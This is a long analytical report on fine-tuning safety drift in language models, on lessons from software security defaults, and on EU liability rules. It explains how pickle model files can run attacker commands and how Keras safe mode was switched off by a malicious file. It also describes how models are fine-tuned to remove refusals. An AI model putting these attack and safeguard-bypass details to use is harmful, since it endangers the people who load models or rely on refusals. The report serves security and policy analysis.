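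It's hard to say how much the missing warning matters. Some people learn from videos, colleagues or published scripts and never open the manual, and others would read a warning and do nothing. But a few lines beside the first example would take almost no work to add, and would reach people who have never heard of safety drift.

### Not knowing, not caring or wanting fewer refusals

Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of the problem, but they didn't survey any. *RiskRAG* offers some indirect support. Developers in that study usually focused on the technical parts of a model card and overlooked the risks, but said they felt enlightened when the researchers showed them relevant ones. They may have said so out of politeness, and the study didn't track what they did afterwards.

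Even a developer who reads the research could be unsure whether fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that people with harmless data for a specific task are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. It found losses of safety in such cases, and suggests that the earlier experiments used safer starting models and lower learning rates. A developer who had read only the earlier work might reasonably skip a safety test.

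A forum thread illustrates the gap between hearing about drift and measuring it. In *Fine tuning and it's effects on model safety*, a user who had read Qi and colleagues' paper asked whether others had seen drift in their own projects. None of the three people who replied gave test results from before and after fine-tuning. One recommended continually retraining models on safety, and another promoted a tool that checks whether a model's answers are consistent.

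Few developers in Gao and colleagues' survey seemed indifferent to harmful output, although it's easy to call something important in a questionnaire. Indifference may be reasonable for some uses. A model that only sorts invoices into categories, and never shows its text to the public, can do little to help someone commit fraud. Some developers may care but lack the time or staff to act, and a census of model cards couldn't distinguish them from indifferent ones.

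**Some people who fine-tune models want fewer refusals.** According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), at least 1,055 publishers put 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safety on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Compressed copies and merged versions bring the total to 12,182. Ajibode and colleagues counted 505,277 active language models on the site at the end of 2025, so the 12,182 make up about 2.4% of them. The real share could be higher, because 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and known publisher, and would miss people who removed refusals without advertising it.

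Convenience made a large difference to this group. Publishers released about 89 such originals a month until late 2025, when a tool reduced the work to one command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. A safety tool that was equally easy to use might also spread faster than today's research code, but only among people who wanted it.

An experiment inside a training tool could separate the three explanations better than another study of model cards. The tool would test refusals before and after training for every user who agreed to take part, show the result to a random half, and offer everyone a free repair. If many people don't know about drift, users who see the result should accept the repair more often than those who don't. About 200 users in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 10% acceptance without the result and 20% with it.

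Researchers could distinguish indifferent users from those who want fewer refusals by having the tool apply the repair automatically for another random group and letting them undo it. Indifferent users would mostly keep the repair, while those who want fewer refusals would undo it. The researchers would also have to ask people why they undid it, since some might do so because the repair made the model worse at its task.

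## What do changes of security defaults in other software show?

In January 2025, PyTorch made a safer way of loading model files the default, about two years after adding it as an option. Python started checking websites' certificates by default in 2014, and GitHub made two-factor login compulsory for many users in 2023. All three changes protected people who had never heard of the risk, as a safety default for fine-tuning would have to. But a program could check automatically whether each of these protections was in place, while there is no agreed test for whether a fine-tuned model is safe.

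### How loading a model can run a program

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain that a pickle file is really a short program, a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored object. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call that function with values from the file. An ordinary model file uses them to rebuild its arrays of numbers. An attacker can use them differently:

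1. The file imports `os.system`, a function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. It supplies a command of the attacker's choice.
3. It calls the function with that command.

The command runs while the model is loading, before the victim has used it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a file that would delete everything on the victim's machine. Researchers have also found real files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to load it first, so these attacks threaten the same people who might accidentally cause safety drift.

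PyTorch's remedy is a restricted loader, which the user turns on with the setting `weights_only=True`. According to PyTorch's description of the original code change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the loader accepts numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and a few other simple types, along with PyTorch's own arrays and parameters. If a file requires any other function or class, loading stops with an error. The loader checks only whether a function or class is on its list of permitted ones, without assessing whether it is dangerous.

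### From option to default

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | PyTorch 1.13 adds the restricted loader as an option |
| July 2024 | PyTorch 2.4 begins to warn users that the default will change |
| November 2024 | The developers change the default in the daily test versions |
| 29 January 2025 | PyTorch 2.6 makes the restricted loader the default for everyone |

*BC-Breaking Change*, a post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, announced the switch to users. It illustrates the danger with a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged large training runs by hiding code in saved models. It also explains which files would stop loading, recommends a tool that finds the affected lines in a user's code, and asks people to report problems to mikaylagawarecki. When version 2.6 came out, PyTorch (2025) described the new default as an important security improvement and acknowledged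 that it would break existing code.

Security researchers had been publicising pickle attacks since 2011, so a clear and serious failure was not enough to make PyTorch's developers change the default. They also needed a replacement that could load most people's files.

### What broke, and how projects turned the protection off

Files that contain only a model's parameters still load as before. Files that contain a complete model object, with its structure as well as its parameters, now fail to load unless the user turns the restriction off. Some other files, including those with arrays from the numerical library NumPy, load only after the user adds the missing functions to the list.

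Kellas and colleagues estimated how many shared models this would affect. They analysed 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered a model only as a pickle file. Of these, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025. The share among all models would be smaller, because many repositories also offer a safer format.

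PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows that the error message includes two ways to get around the error. Users can add the blocked function to the list, or set `weights_only=False` and load the file without restrictions. The message warns them to do either only if they trust the file's source. The first option is much safer, but the second takes a few seconds and works for almost any file.

Some projects have made that choice for their users. The models of flair, a library for analysing text, need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list, so flair's loading function turns the restriction off. One of these models has had more than a million downloads. Someone who loads it through flair doesn't see this setting and gets no protection from PyTorch's default.

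PyTorch also has two environment variables, which are set outside the program and let people change how models load without editing the code. One forces the restricted loader on, even where a programmer has turned it off. The other turns it off, but only where the programmer didn't specify a setting. A company can therefore use the first to override a library like flair, although models that need the extra functions will then fail to load.

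### Flaws in the restricted loader

The restricted loader also had serious flaws. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public software vulnerability database, the researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. OSV published the entry in April 2025 and rated the flaw critical. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, so it put people who had turned the option on early at risk, but not those who waited until version 2.6 made it the default.

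The same researcher found another flaw that did affect the new default. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reported in January that a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10 fixed the flaw, but fixes reach users slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a version of Linux, as still vulnerable, including PyTorch 2.6.

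Even with both flaws, the new default is safer than the old one, because the unrestricted loader lets any file run code without exploiting a flaw. The developers had promised only an incremental improvement, and PyTorch's manual now warns that memory corruption may still be possible. A default that sometimes fails can still be worth having, as long as users don't rely on it too heavily.

Keras, another machine-learning library, has a "safe mode", on by default, that is meant to stop model files from running hidden code. The name can encourage users to trust it too much. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found several ways around it. One malicious file used Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off while the model was loading. For files in an older format, Keras accepted the setting but ignored it without warning.

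Keras's developers fixed these problems, but Google's security team told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that labels like this made them trust a feature more. A fine-tuning library that added 5% refusals to the training data and called the setting `safe=True` could mislead users in the same way.

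### Safetensors, a safer and faster format

Hugging Face took a different approach in September 2022 by releasing safetensors, a file format that can't contain executable instructions. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists the name and type of each array, and the rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers.

The safetensors format still needed careful checking. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that someone could append extra data to a valid file, so that two programs might read the same file as two different models. The format's simplicity also limits what it supports, and PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, describes it as the safest format but the most restricted.

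Casey and colleagues studied how the safetensors format spread among 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were created before the format existed and were still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, so few owners seem to have converted their models by hand. The tool makes the new file and sends it to the repository's owner, who only has to accept it.

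By August 2024, owners across all of Hugging Face had accepted only 13.9% of the tool's proposals and had not answered 83.5%. These figures probably understate owners' willingness to switch, because anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, and some owners may have abandoned theirs. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93%. In the few proposals that drew real discussion, developers mostly wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported files that were corrupted or wouldn't load.

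Safetensors also had an advantage unrelated to security. One developer said the point was "not so much" the precaution as that the files loaded much faster. People who choose the format for speed get the protection even if they don't care about it. Methods for preserving refusals seldom have a side benefit like this, and some make the model slightly worse at its task. Kim and colleagues' gentler training settings come closest, since they didn't lower utility.

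Adding a safe format doesn't remove the unsafe one. Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files, which programs can still load.

### Models that bring their own code

Some models need new code as well as new weights, for example because they use an unusual type of layer. Transformers, like TRL, runs such code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads the Python files in the model's repository and runs them with all the user's permissions.

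Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted models with custom code on five sites:

| Site | Share that has custom code | Number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | all 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | all 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 out of 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 out of 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 out of 2,107,935 |

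A small share of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, but they include important models such as DeepSeek-R1. The number added each month grew from dozens in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Most of this code is probably harmless. One scanner reported weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than three-quarters of its warnings concerned a minor programming habit. None of the five sites fully isolates the code from the rest of the user's computer.

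The flag is a safe default, but someone who wants to use a model with custom code usually has to turn the protection off, so instructions routinely include that step. Most PyTorch users, by contrast, can accept the loader's new default and still load their models. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions about the flag and found that many users didn't understand what they were agreeing to. Some thought it only let the library read information about the model, and others confused it with choosing a particular version.

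A safety check for fine-tuning could end up the same way. If a tool stopped whenever a model's refusal rate fell, and one setting let the user continue, that setting would soon appear in tutorials and forum answers. Users would copy it without learning why the tool had stopped.

### How much unsafe practice remains

Two surveys of Hugging Face suggest that newer repositories use pickle much less than older ones. Both cover repositories with at least about 1,000 downloads a month.

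| Survey | Repositories | With pickle files |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | 16,661 of any age | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 new ones | 9.3% |

The large gap between 44.9% and 9.3% suggests that most people who publish popular new models now use formats other than pickle. It doesn't show that the overall share fell by that much, because *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) left out older repositories, which people still download. The methods also differed, since Qin, Li and colleagues checked whether doubtful files really used pickle, while Kellas and colleagues relied on file names. Repositories with pickle files had more than two billion downloads a month in early 2025, so the old files will matter for years.

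Safer formats for new models don't stop people from using risky old ones. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of these (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 public GitHub projects. People had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models to make 419 new ones. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and the model that appeared most often was one that Hugging Face uses for testing.

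Nguyen and colleagues then examined how 817 projects handled the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of who had made the model or whether someone had altered it. The researchers found 533 places where a program could load a dangerous file. In 272, the program used a function without a safeguard, and in the other 261, the programmer had turned a safeguard off or not asked for it. They separately found 48 places where the code set `trust_remote_code=True`.

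The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger, because it includes programs that call PyTorch's loader without mentioning `weights_only`. Those programs had no protection before version 2.6, but PyTorch now uses the restricted loader when the setting is left out, so the same code became safer when the user updated PyTorch. The programmers didn't have to read a warning or change anything, which is the main advantage of a default over an option.

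### Web certificates and two-factor login

Python's developers had made a similar change ten years earlier. A website proves its identity with a certificate that names the site and is signed by a trusted organisation. Python's standard tools for fetching web pages used to encrypt the connection without checking the certificate, so an attacker who intercepted the connection could pose as a bank. In PEP 476 (2014), a formal proposal to change Python, Alex Gaynor argued for checking certificates by default. Python 2.7.9 made this the default in December 2014, and Python 3.4.3 did the same two months later.

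The change stopped some programs from connecting, particularly to internal sites for which companies had made their own certificates. Gaynor answered that these connections had already been failing, but silently. Programmers could turn off the certificate check in their code, and Python's developers later added an environment variable for people who couldn't edit the program. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to companies, at first shipped Python with the check switched off. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many programs still bypass it.

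Gaynor limited the proposal to web connections. Web browsers already rejected bad certificates, so most websites had good ones. Many email servers did not, so the check would have caused too many false alarms there. A maintainer could similarly limit a safety default, for example to chat models and conversational data, though Seth and colleagues' results show that the type of data only roughly predicts how much safety a model will lose.

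There are better adoption figures for GitHub's switch to two-factor login. This kind of login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to publish malicious software under someone else's name. In May 2022, when it was still voluntary for most people, GitHub reported that about 16.5% of its active users had it, compared with only 6.4% on npm, its site for sharing JavaScript packages.

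In 2023, GitHub began to require two-factor login from people who contribute code, one group at a time. Each person had 45 days to set it up, with a short extension, before losing normal access. GitHub reported in 2024 that nearly 95% of the contributors it had told to enrol in 2023 had done so. The two percentages cover different groups, and the contributors may have been more interested in security than the average user, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. GitHub could enforce its rule because people have to log in to its servers. Hosted fine-tuning services have similar power, unlike open-source libraries.

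### Would the same conditions hold for safety drift?

The successful changes had several things in common, although not every change had all of them.

| Condition | PyTorch's loader | Python's certificate check | GitHub's two-factor login | Safety drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear failure | A file runs an attacker's code | A false site passes as a real one | A stolen password opens an account | The model refuses less, by an amount that varies |
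| Pass-or-fail test | Is every function on the list? | Is the certificate valid for this site? | Has the user set up a second proof? | None agreed |
| Low cost | Most files load as before | Most sites work as before | A few minutes, then an extra step at login | Low for data mixing, apart from over-refusal |
| Warning period | Six months | None | 45 days | Possible |
| Escape route | Add a function, or turn it off | Turn it off | None for those required to enrol | Easy to provide |
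| One group in control | PyTorch's maintainers | Python's developers | GitHub | Several groups |

**The most important difference is that model safety has no comparably consistent test.** PyTorch's loader gives the same result every time it reads the same file. Bandit's *B614*, a rule in a program that scans code for security problems, can find unsafe calls to the loader without running them. Safety scores vary with the benchmark, the grader and the random seed, so a tool that uses one needs a pass limit. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests on average, a test of 100 such requests would usually produce between one and nine harmful answers, so the model would sometimes pass and sometimes fail with a limit of five.

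More prompts would make the result steadier but wouldn't settle what the test should measure. Nobody wants a model file to steal their passwords, but people disagree about what a model should refuse. A company that trains a model to analyse computer viruses needs it to answer questions that a school's chatbot should refuse, and some people fine-tune models to remove refusals. A single limit built into a library would be wrong for many of its users.

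**The failure is also harder to notice.** The evidence for safety drift comes from experiments and tests of published models, not from a well-known incident like the ByteDance attack. The harm also falls on different people. The restricted loader protects the person who loads the file, so that person has a reason to tolerate an occasional error. When someone uses a fine-tuned model to commit fraud, the victim may be a stranger to the model's owner.

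Some safety methods would have acceptable overhead as defaults. Mixing refusals into the training data adds little overhead, but it changes every model, including those that would have stayed safe without it. PyTorch's check leaves the parameters of any model that passes it unchanged. TRL's maintainers could make the chunked loss a default partly because it doesn't change the resulting parameters either.

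A fine-tuning tool could easily add a warning, but it couldn't target the warning as PyTorch could, by showing it to exactly the people whose code relied on the old default. The tool can't tell in advance whose model will lose refusals, so it would have to warn everyone who trains a chat model, including people training on mathematics data that would do little damage. Many would learn to ignore the warning. Python's default changed without a warning period, so a long one isn't essential.

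An opt-out is just as simple to provide, but users keep more protection if they can turn off only part of it. PyTorch lets users allow one extra function and keep the rest of the protection. A fine-tuning library could similarly let a pharmacy leave out the refusals about medicines and keep those about fraud. If the only choice is on or off, people with one unusual need will lose all the protection, as flair's users did.

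No single group controls fine-tuning the way PyTorch's maintainers control its loader, so a new default in TRL would not reach some tools. This obstacle is less serious than the lack of a test, because TRL alone has a great many users.

Fine-tuning tools lack a test for whether a model is safe, but they could check something simpler. PyTorch's loader checks files against a list of what is allowed instead of trying to detect malicious ones. This check is much easier, though it rejects some harmless files and has let some malicious ones through. Programs that try to detect malicious files make many mistakes. In Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%).

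For fine-tuning, the simpler question could be whether anyone has tested the model's refusals since training ended, which a tool can report as yes or no. A "yes" wouldn't mean the model was safe, so the label would have to read "refusals tested" and include the result.

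## Who is responsible for safety after fine-tuning, and should safety be a default?

Under EU law, a company that fine-tunes a model and sells a product built on it carries most of the responsibility if the product hurts someone, while the maintainers of an open-source library carry very little. A typical fine-tuning job is thousands of times too small to give anyone the legal duties of a model developer, and those duties don't specifically require an ordinary chat model to keep refusing harmful requests. Supporters of safety defaults want training tools to fill this gap. Opponents don't want a tool to decide what its users' models refuse. A default that only tests the model would avoid much of this disagreement.

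### Who could act

| Party | What it controls | Reason to act | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Original safety training, safety data, licence | Its name is on the model | It can't see what people do with downloaded weights |
| Library maintainer | Defaults, examples, warnings | Many users benefit from one change | More code to maintain, and complaints from users |
| Hosting platform | Upload process, model card template | Trust in the site | Extra steps may put off uploaders |
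| Fine-tuner | Training data, settings, finished weights | Liability, if the model goes into a product | Time, cost, or not knowing about drift |
| Deployer | System prompt, filters, access | It hears from customers | It may not have the original model to compare |

The fine-tuner and the deployer are often the same company. Seth and colleagues argue that the fine-tuner is usually best placed to measure or repair drift, because the drift is in the fine-tuned model, not the one the developer released. For example, when Meta releases Llama, it can't test a medical chatbot that someone else will build from it a year later.

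Fine-tuners often lack the best materials for restoring a model's safety training, though. Stanford HAI's policy brief found that most companies kept their safety guardrails private even when they released the model. The brief recommends that policymakers encourage companies to share them, so that customers can restore the safety training after fine-tuning.

### When does a fine-tuner become a model provider?

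The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning someone else's model makes a person the provider of the new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the fine-tuner as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

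The Commission estimates the computation for a typical language model, in arithmetic operations, as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. One of its examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so *C* is about 7.5 × 10²² and the threshold for a fine-tuner is about 2.5 × 10²².

Suppose a company fine-tunes this model with LoRA on 50,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and keeps TRL's default of three passes. That makes 75 million tokens, and the formula gives

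$$6 \times (3.8 \times 10^9) \times (7.5 \times 10^7) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{18}$$

The job is about 15,000 times too small to reach the threshold. Its actual compute is even lower than this estimate, because LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, which saves roughly a third of the work. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This would take more than five years on a single Nvidia A100 running at the speed the Commission assumes in another example.

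If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the computation used to train the original model, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The job above would fall even further below these thresholds.

The Commission chose computation as a sign that a model has changed substantially, but computation is a poor guide to safety drift. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama-2 took only five training steps. Because the one-third test is only indicative, a regulator could argue that such an attack on a very powerful open-weight model changes its systemic risk, however little computation it takes. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can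 settle the question. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, criticises the conditions as vague and the computing thresholds as impractical.

Passing the threshold wouldn't do much to preserve refusals either. The new provider has to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. If it releases the model under a genuinely open licence, it can skip most of the documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

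### What changed in 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also published new answers on fine-tuning. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that duties may shift according to how much someone modifies a model and who controls the result. The 2025 guidelines already suggested that when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through a company's interface, whoever holds the weights may count as its modifier.

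A separate set of duties covers high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, regardless of the amount of computation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can become its provider. A bank that fine-tuned a chat model to assess borrowers, like the one in Seth and colleagues' example, could therefore have to meet the full requirements. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

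Since 2 December 2026, it has been an offence for companies to put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to stop it producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual depictions of identifiable people. The rule covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to text-only chatbots. But a company could break it by accidentally weakening an image model's safeguards during fine-tuning.

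### How the law treats open-source tools

EU legislators deliberately kept most of these duties away from people who write open-source tools. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, the law shouldn't hold them to the duties of companies that use their work. It only encourages them to adopt documentation practices such as model cards. Companies that supply tools for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to share information with its provider, but Article 25(4), as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, exempts tools released to the public under an open licence. TRL and PEFT fit this description, but SafeTune may not because its licence forbids commercial exploitation.

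Similarly, when someone uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository, the Commission treats the uploader as the provider, not the company that hosts the repository.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the Act's open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques". For example, a company that builds a high-risk system with free tools still has its duties under the Act, even if the maintainer of those tools is exempt.

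### Who pays when someone gets hurt?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new compensation rules for products that reach the European market after 8 December 2026. It covers software, and an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the school chatbot from Qi and colleagues' example gives a pupil dangerous advice about medicines and the pupil is injured, the family has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the technical questions are too difficult for them, a court can presume either point once they have shown that it is likely.

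The company that sold the chatbot is the obvious defendant, and most of its excuses are weak:

- It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but researchers have been publishing evidence of safety drift since 2023.
- It could point to the model developer's disclaimer, but a contract can't limit what a company owes the injured person.
- If it counts as having substantially modified someone else's product, it could argue that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. This is hard to show with LoRA, because the added matrices affect the whole model's behaviour.

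Testing the model's safety before and after training would help with the last argument. If the original model gave the same dangerous advice, the company would have some evidence that fine-tuning wasn't to blame. It could then try to recover part of the money from the model's developer.

The directive has two large gaps. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so someone who loses their savings to a fraud planned with a fine-tuned model would have to rely on national law. It also excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity, so it probably doesn't apply to a fine-tuned model that a hobbyist shares for free.

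The legal position of a company that gives away a training library is less clear, because supplying something for free can still be commercial. According to the European Union's explanatory text, source code on its own isn't a product. A chatbot built on the finished model also doesn't contain the training library, so a claim against the library's maintainers would be difficult.

The directive may discourage companies from advertising safety features. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. A company that sold a "safe fine-tuning" tool could therefore face a claim that the seller of a plain training tool would not. This is another reason to name a feature after what it does, such as "add refusals".

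### What the licences require

Open-weight licences add little to these duties. None of the four below requires a safety test after fine-tuning.

| Licence | Example | Limits on use | Conditions for sharing a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | Qwen3 | None | Include the licence and mark changed files |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama-3.1-8B | Acceptable-use policy; special permission for the largest companies | Include the licence and start the model's name with "Llama" |
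| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 3 | Prohibited-use policy | Bind recipients to the same restrictions |

All four supply the model without a warranty. Meta's licence also requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model, and its acceptable-use policy forbids them to hide known dangers of their system from the people who use it. This rule could discourage testing, because a fine-tuner who measured a sharp fall in refusals and didn't disclose it might breach the policy, while one who never ran a test would have no known danger to disclose.

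A model developer could write stricter terms, but might then lose the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission requires that anyone be free to modify the model, and it rejects licences that demand extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence requires such permission from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to divide responsibility for fine-tuned models by contract. This works for two businesses that negotiate, but hardly for a model that thousands of strangers download.

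### The case for a safety default

Qi and colleagues made the most direct proposal in 2023, suggesting that open-source trainers mix in safety data by default. In the Stanford HAI brief, several of the same researchers made the milder recommendation that customers be told a model's guardrails may not survive fine-tuning. They also warned that a customer who relied on those guardrails could face liability.

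A developer who skips a safety test saves time, but a stranger may be harmed as a result. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. The new directive does this for injuries but not for fraud, and safety defaults could partly fill that gap.

Defaults also reach people who don't know they have a choice, as PyTorch's safer loader did. Nobody seems to have measured how often people change the settings of fine-tuning tools, so this argument relies on experience with other software.

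If the fine-tuner is best placed to measure drift, it makes sense to build the measurement into the fine-tuning tool. This supports testing each finished model by default, but not applying the same safety technique to every model before measuring its drift.

### The case against

Some people see a training library as a neutral tool, like a compiler, whose makers aren't responsible for what others build with it. TRL's maintainers don't seem to have made this argument in public. EU legislators came close to making it in Recital 89, although they were deciding what the law should require of toolmakers, not what toolmakers should choose to do.

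The comparison with a compiler is only partly right. A training library's defaults, such as the learning rate, may already affect refusals, so leaving safety out doesn't make them neutral. But a set of examples that teaches a model which requests to refuse differs from a setting that happens to affect refusals, because someone has to write a policy for the examples to follow.

Eric Hartford, who publishes models trained without refusals, argued in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*, that built-in refusals reflect one culture's politics and obstruct legitimate work such as fiction and research. Hartford also argued that people should control the models on their own computers, and that they could add whatever alignment they wanted to a model that started with none. The post is about models, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a training library that adds refusals its user didn't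 ask for.

Moderators have a practical version of the same complaint, as Ayala's trouble with Microsoft's screen showed. An open-source default would be less of an obstacle because users could switch it off, but only if they noticed it. Someone training a model to label abusive posts might find that it refused to process some of them, and spend days looking for the cause.

Safety defaults are meant for careless users, although attackers will switch them off. The other objections apply mainly to defaults that change the model, and much less to those that measure it. Hartford, for example, could welcome a report that a model refuses 3% of harmful requests.

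### Four compromises

The costs below use the earlier assumptions of one second per answer and $2 an hour for a GPU. For the automatic report, the original and fine-tuned models each receive 440 harmful and 440 harmless requests.

| Proposal | Cost to the maintainer | Cost to the fine-tuner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented recipe | One page to write and update | About 5% more training time, for those who follow it | Only people who look for it will find it |
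| Warning before training | A few lines of code | A moment's reading | It says nothing about the user's own model |
| Automatic safety report | Test requests, a grader and continuing support | About half an hour, or $1 | It finds a problem without fixing it |
| Added refusals for aligned chat models only | A refusal dataset, a way to recognise chat models, and complaints | About 5% more training time, and some needless refusals | It changes models that would have stayed safe |

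The recipe and the warning take so little work to add that the arguments against defaults hardly apply to them. They would work better together, since a warning is more useful if it links to instructions. The warning also comes closest to what Stanford HAI's researchers asked for.

Limiting added refusals to aligned chat models wouldn't affect people who train base models, including those who follow Hartford's approach. The tool would need to reliably distinguish base models from chat models. It could look for a chat template, the file that sets out how to format a conversation, but some base models come with one too. The limit wouldn't help moderators or virus analysts, who often start from chat models. Researchers' results could also change after a software update, even if they kept the same data and settings.

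**An automatic report** fits the evidence best because drift varies widely between models. It makes a ten-hour job about 5% longer but doubles the length of a half-hour one, so the tool should run it once on the final model, not after every experiment. Model developers could halve the added time by publishing their own results on the same test. Maintainers would have the hardest job because they would have to choose the requests and the grader, and answer users who disagreed with the score.

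Some companies might turn the report off for fear of creating evidence against themselves, because under the new directive a court can order them to hand over relevant documents once the injured person has a plausible case. But a company is liable for a defective product whether or not it knew about the defect, so skipping the test wouldn't protect it from such a claim. It would also leave the company without a record of how the original model behaved.

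Hosting platforms could run the test instead. Giving 440 harmful requests to each of the roughly 505,000 active language models that Ajibode and colleagues counted would cost Hugging Face about $124,000 at the same rates, and more if many of the models were large. This would cover models from every training tool, including tools whose maintainers had rejected a default, but not the private models that companies build into their own products, which only those companies can test.
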